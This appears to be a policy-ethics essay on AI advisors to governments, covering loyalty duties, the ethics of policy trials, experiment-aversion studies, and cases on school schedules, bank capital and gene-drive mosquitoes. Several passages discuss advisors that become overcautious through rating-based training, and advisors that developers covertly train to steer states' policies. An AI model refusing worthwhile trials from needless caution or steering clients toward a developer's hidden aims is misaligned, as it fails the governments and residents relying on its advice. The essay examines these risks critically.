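A client normally expects an advisor to give the best advice for that client. Genasci Smith, Wu and King argue in *Designing Loyalty* (2026) that companies that develop or operate AI agents for consumers should have a legal duty of loyalty, at least in areas such as finance and healthcare. These companies would have to act in the user's best interests, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. The main concern is commercial bias, such as a shopping agent that steers people toward its owner's products. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would also restrict agents from benefiting at their users' expense.

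The same reasoning applies to state agencies as to consumers. If an advisor recommends a trial to an agency mainly because other states would learn from it, the advice serves those states as well as the agency, even if nobody profits. The developer could disclose this, but Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure is not enough for consumers, who may never see the options an agent rejected. A large agency has analysts who can ask about those options, but a small one may be in much the same position as a consumer.

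A loyal advisor should count what the client itself will learn, so the client's interest and the general interest conflict less than they may seem to. In the example above, a state that looks three years past the trial expects to gain 12 from what it learns, and the other 49 states expect to gain 588 between them. If the trial loses less than 12 on average, a loyal advisor should recommend it. If it loses more than 600, the loss exceeds what all 50 states together expect to gain, and the trial should not be run. The two interests conflict only between those figures, where the other states could pay the client to run the trial. For instance, a trial that loses 20 leaves the state 8 worse off, which the others could cover for about 0.16 each.

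The choice of client also matters. An agency head may worry more about bad publicity than residents do about a mediocre year, so the best advice for the official may be to avoid a trial that would benefit residents. An advisor loyal to the residents would be more willing to recommend the trial, even if it gave no weight to other states.

### When may a government experiment on its residents?

In 2010, New York City tested Homebase, a program that helps households at risk of homelessness with things like rent arrears and legal referrals. Of the 415 households in the trial, 208 were randomly chosen to get help and 207 were not. Critics objected that the city was withholding help that already seemed to work. MacKay (2018), in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*, uses the case to work out what governments owe the people in their trials. (An RCT is a randomized controlled trial.)

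Under the principle of clinical equipoise, medical researchers may assign patients to treatments at random only if experts reasonably disagree about which is better. The usual justification is a doctor's duty to patients, which social scientists don't have. MacKay argues that governments have a comparable duty to provide residents with things such as education, housing and healthcare. Governments should therefore compare every policy in a trial with the best proven policy that respects people's rights and that they could afford if they raised and spent money justly. Experts must either reasonably disagree about whether the trial policy is better than that one, or know that it is. MacKay's principle does not cover matters outside these duties, such as rules about traffic flow.

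MacKay does not give a final verdict on Homebase. The city had some evidence that the program worked, because shelter entry had grown more slowly in districts with it than in similar districts without it. But the city already turned away about 1,500 eligible households a year for lack of money, so the trial did not reduce the number of households the program helped. If a just budget could have covered everyone, the city wronged the 207 households. If it could not, and no other affordable policy was known to work, the trial was consistent with the principle.

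Some critics think that informed consent is enough to make a trial ethical. MacKay replies that people often misjudge whether taking part is good for them. He adds that consent may not always be necessary, because governments have the authority to change policies without asking each resident. The equipoise principle is also disputed. Picchio defends it for trials in development economics in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics*, while *Why it's time to stop considering Evidence-Based Policy and Evidence-Based Medicine* argues that clinical equipoise cannot have an equivalent in policy.

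If MacKay is right, governments should not preserve heterogeneity for its own sake. Suppose a state knows that its reading program is ten points worse than one it could afford. Keeping pupils in the worse program to give other states a comparison would wrong those pupils. MacKay's principle does permit a trial of the untested program that might average either 82 or 58, because nobody knows whether it is better. A policy with a 20% chance of being better is harder to judge. If experts all accept those odds, they do not disagree, which suggests that the principle forbids the trial, but they also do not know that the policy is worse. Exploration theory recommends many trials of this kind, so an advisor built on it could recommend some that the principle forbids.

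MacKay does allow some trials of policies known to be worse than the best one. The trial must be the only way to get good evidence, and participants must not get something known to be worse than what the government currently provides. The government must also be unlikely to adopt the best policy soon, and likely to adopt the tested policy if it works. A state that refuses to pay for the best tutoring program might test a cheaper one under these conditions.

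Variety can also mean unequal treatment. In *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* (2020), MacKay points out that random assignment produces evidence but also gives people different benefits. Differences between states do this too, and some of them should disappear. Before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, American states differed greatly in whether Black citizens could vote in practice. An advisor trained only to preserve differences would treat unequal access to voting like a difference between reading programs. To avoid this, its developer would have to decide where states may differ, and much of politics is disagreement about that.

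### Would people accept more trials?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director had it printed on doctors' badges, and some that the director put it on posters. Others read that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which worked better. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges averaged 3.9, the posters 4.4 and the experiment 2.7. In later scenarios, the shares who objected included these:

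| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment comparing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plans | 19% | 19% | 37% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12% | 28% | 32% |
| Reducing poverty | 24% | 11% | 35% |
| Basic income | 21% | 19% | 22% |

People's objections were not always consistent. Across four of the experiments, 18% of those who read about a trial complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although the policy also applied to everyone without their consent.

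Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, doubted that people object to experiments as such. Suppose one dessert contains dairy, which 30% of guests cannot eat, and the other contains peanuts, which a different 30% cannot eat. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of guests, but a random choice between them is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes randomness. The retirement figures in the table fit this explanation, since up to 38% could have objected to one policy or the other. In their reanalysis of seven scenarios, experiments had an average rating of 3.48, compared with an estimated 3.44 for each person's less preferred policy. They had to estimate the second figure because each participant had rated only one option.

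The original researchers disagreed, and *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reported that even people who approved of both policies objected to experiments comparing them. Another team later called the effect neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the team's own direct replication had reproduced it. Some people do seem to dislike experiments in some situations, but it is unclear how common this is.

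Disapproval of experiments may also matter less when people have to decide. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a program that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% thought an experiment was the most morally appropriate way to test two methods of encouraging people to take part. But 61% said they would choose or prefer one, and 72% of another group chose one when their choice could determine how the program treated 200 real households, as did 67% of 75 policymakers and practitioners. Experiments may have been more appealing here because participants could later earn money by predicting the results, and because reminders about refrigerators are harmless. The study still suggests that officials may run trials that they would not rate as the most moral option.

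This difference could matter for training because developers often train models on people's ratings of answers. Rating whether a recommended trial sounds appropriate is much like the judgment that produced the 39% figure, so this kind of training could make an advisor more wary of trials than its clients are. Developers could test this guess by comparing officials' ratings with the choices the same officials make.

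### A developer's power over governments

A company that trains its advisor to steer states toward different policies is choosing to give some states different recommendations than they would otherwise have received. Residents did not elect the company and cannot vote it out, and a governor may not know that the advisor was trained this way.

One argument for training advisors to preserve heterogeneity is that no advisor is neutral. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, ethical training made a model more cautious, although that was not its purpose, so developers may already be unintentionally influencing how many policies governments try. This is a good reason to measure and correct the effect, but a weaker reason to set a target for heterogeneity. A client can check whether an advisor's forecasts are accurate and whether it deducts more for risk than the client would. But a state's own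 goals don't determine how different it should be from its neighbors. That depends on how much this year's pupils should give up for later ones, and on how people weigh local choice against equal treatment. One company's setting would also apply to every client, so if the company overvalued variety, all fifty states would get too many poor recommendations at once.

The most defensible training would therefore remove the advisor's unintended caution and short-sightedness, and teach it to explain who would learn what from a trial. An advisor that assigns different policies to different states should need permission from a public body, such as a group of states that agree to the arrangement and can leave it.

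### Alternatives that leave the advisor neutral

Governments could also change the incentives and leave the advice alone:

| | Does it reduce caution? | Does it reduce correlation? |
|---|---|---|
| Central funding for pilots | Yes | Only if the money goes to different policies |
| Compensation for failed trials | Yes | Not by itself |
| Several model providers | No | Partly |
| Sunset clauses | Yes, by limiting the loss | Only slightly |
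| Required evaluation | No, and it may increase it | No |

Funding and compensation pay a state for what others learn from it. In the earlier example, a new policy yields 70 with a probability of 0.3 and 45 otherwise, while the present policy yields 50. An advisor with a penalty of 0.04 per unit of variance values the new policy at 47.25 and rejects it. A grant of 2.75 before the trial would change that recommendation. A promise to pay about 2.5 if the trial fails would also change it, and would cost only 1.75 on average because the central government would pay 70% of the time. Compensation is cheaper because it also reduces the spread of results. However, it gives the state less reason to make the trial succeed, and money paid to a state treasury does not make up for a year of schooling that pupils have lost. A grant avoids the incentive problem, but officials may direct it to political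 allies or to places where the policy is likely to look good, as in China's trials.

Buying from several providers makes advice less correlated, but perhaps not by much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that different companies' models make highly correlated forecasting errors, and that using several of them does not provide as much diversity as using several human forecasters. It suggests that regulators might require organizations to assess that diversity when they use AI to judge the same risks. Regulators could also limit market share. Creel and Hellman, whom Hedden and Raghavan cite, propose making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. A similar rule for government advice would not require anyone to decide how much policies should differ.

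Using several models may make states' decisions less alike if each state consults a different one. But states that all follow the majority of the same panel still share one advisor. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that unanimous advice from several AIs put pressure on people to conform, and that even a single dissenting opinion eased it. Panels should therefore show minority views. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which is about AI agents that do research, recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and model families and recording each one's judgment before it sees the others'. An agency could do the same with its advisors and its own staff.

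A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This limits the loss from a bad policy, so a cautious advisor would mark the policy down less for its risk. But good policies can lapse too, and this is a real risk, given that American cities rarely kept new messages that had worked in their own trials. If every state's law expired in the same year and every legislature asked the same advisor about renewal, the states might all make the same choice.

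Required evaluation lets other states learn from existing variety, though it adds none. This is close to the role Mill gave central government. It may also make officials more cautious, because failures become public. Combining it with compensation would help, because officials could then report a failure without having to defend its whole cost.

### A school schedule, a bank rule and an engineered mosquito

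Suppose a school district considers starting its high schools at 8:30 instead of 7:30. It could try this in six of its twenty schools for a year and then change back. Families would have to rearrange childcare and the district would reroute buses, but the trial would affect few people elsewhere. MacKay's principle applies because education is one of the duties he describes, and the trial satisfies it if experts disagree about whether the extra sleep is worth the disruption. A loyal advisor that looks more than a year ahead should suggest this pilot. If it doesn't, its developer should correct its caution or short-sightedness, and can do so without taking a view on how much districts should differ. The remaining problem is correlation, because an advisor shared by many districts might suggest 8:30 to all of them. A state education office could address that openly by funding trials of several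 start times and comparing the results.

A bank-capital rule sets how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners, whose money absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Suppose one country wants to try a lower requirement. If its banks fail, the losses may spread to banks abroad, so other countries would bear part of the risk. Regulators would also learn little from the trial. If a banking crisis happens once every twenty years on average, a five-year trial has a 77% chance of not including one. The lower requirement would then look like a success, because banks would have lent more without a crisis. Other countries might copy it on that evidence, or lower their own requirements to stop banks from moving away.

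An advisor trained to keep capital rules different could therefore do serious harm. But if every regulator uses the same model to decide which assets are safe, banks everywhere may buy the same assets, and one mistake could damage them all. Regulators could agree on a common minimum, let any country set a stricter rule, and use independently built models to test how banks would cope in a crisis. Variety is valuable here mainly in how regulators judge risk. Compensation would be a bad idea, because it would pay a country for taking risks with other countries' banks.

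Suppose a government considers releasing mosquitoes with an engineered gene that would spread through the wild population and stop it from carrying malaria. If the gene spreads as intended, the government cannot recall it. Australia released cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles that were damaging sugarcane, but the toads did little to control the beetles and are still spreading. Mosquitoes also cross borders, so a neighboring country cannot wait for the first country's results before deciding whether to take part.

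Separate decisions are the main danger in this case, because one government acting alone could commit all the others. An advisor that randomized separately for each government would add to this risk, whereas a shared recommendation to wait would reduce it. Policy equipoise does not solve the problem either, because experts might reasonably disagree about whether the release would do more good than existing malaria programs. The principle concerns how well policies work, not whether they can be reversed or whether people in other countries have agreed to the risk.

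Refusing forever to release mosquitoes with self-spreading genes would also do harm, since malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Researchers can learn much from reversible steps, such as cage experiments and releases of insects whose altered genes die out after a few generations. An advisor should recommend those steps where they are safe, and central funding could pay for them. A body representing all the countries the mosquitoes could reach should decide whether to allow a self-spreading release, and it should get advice from more than one source.
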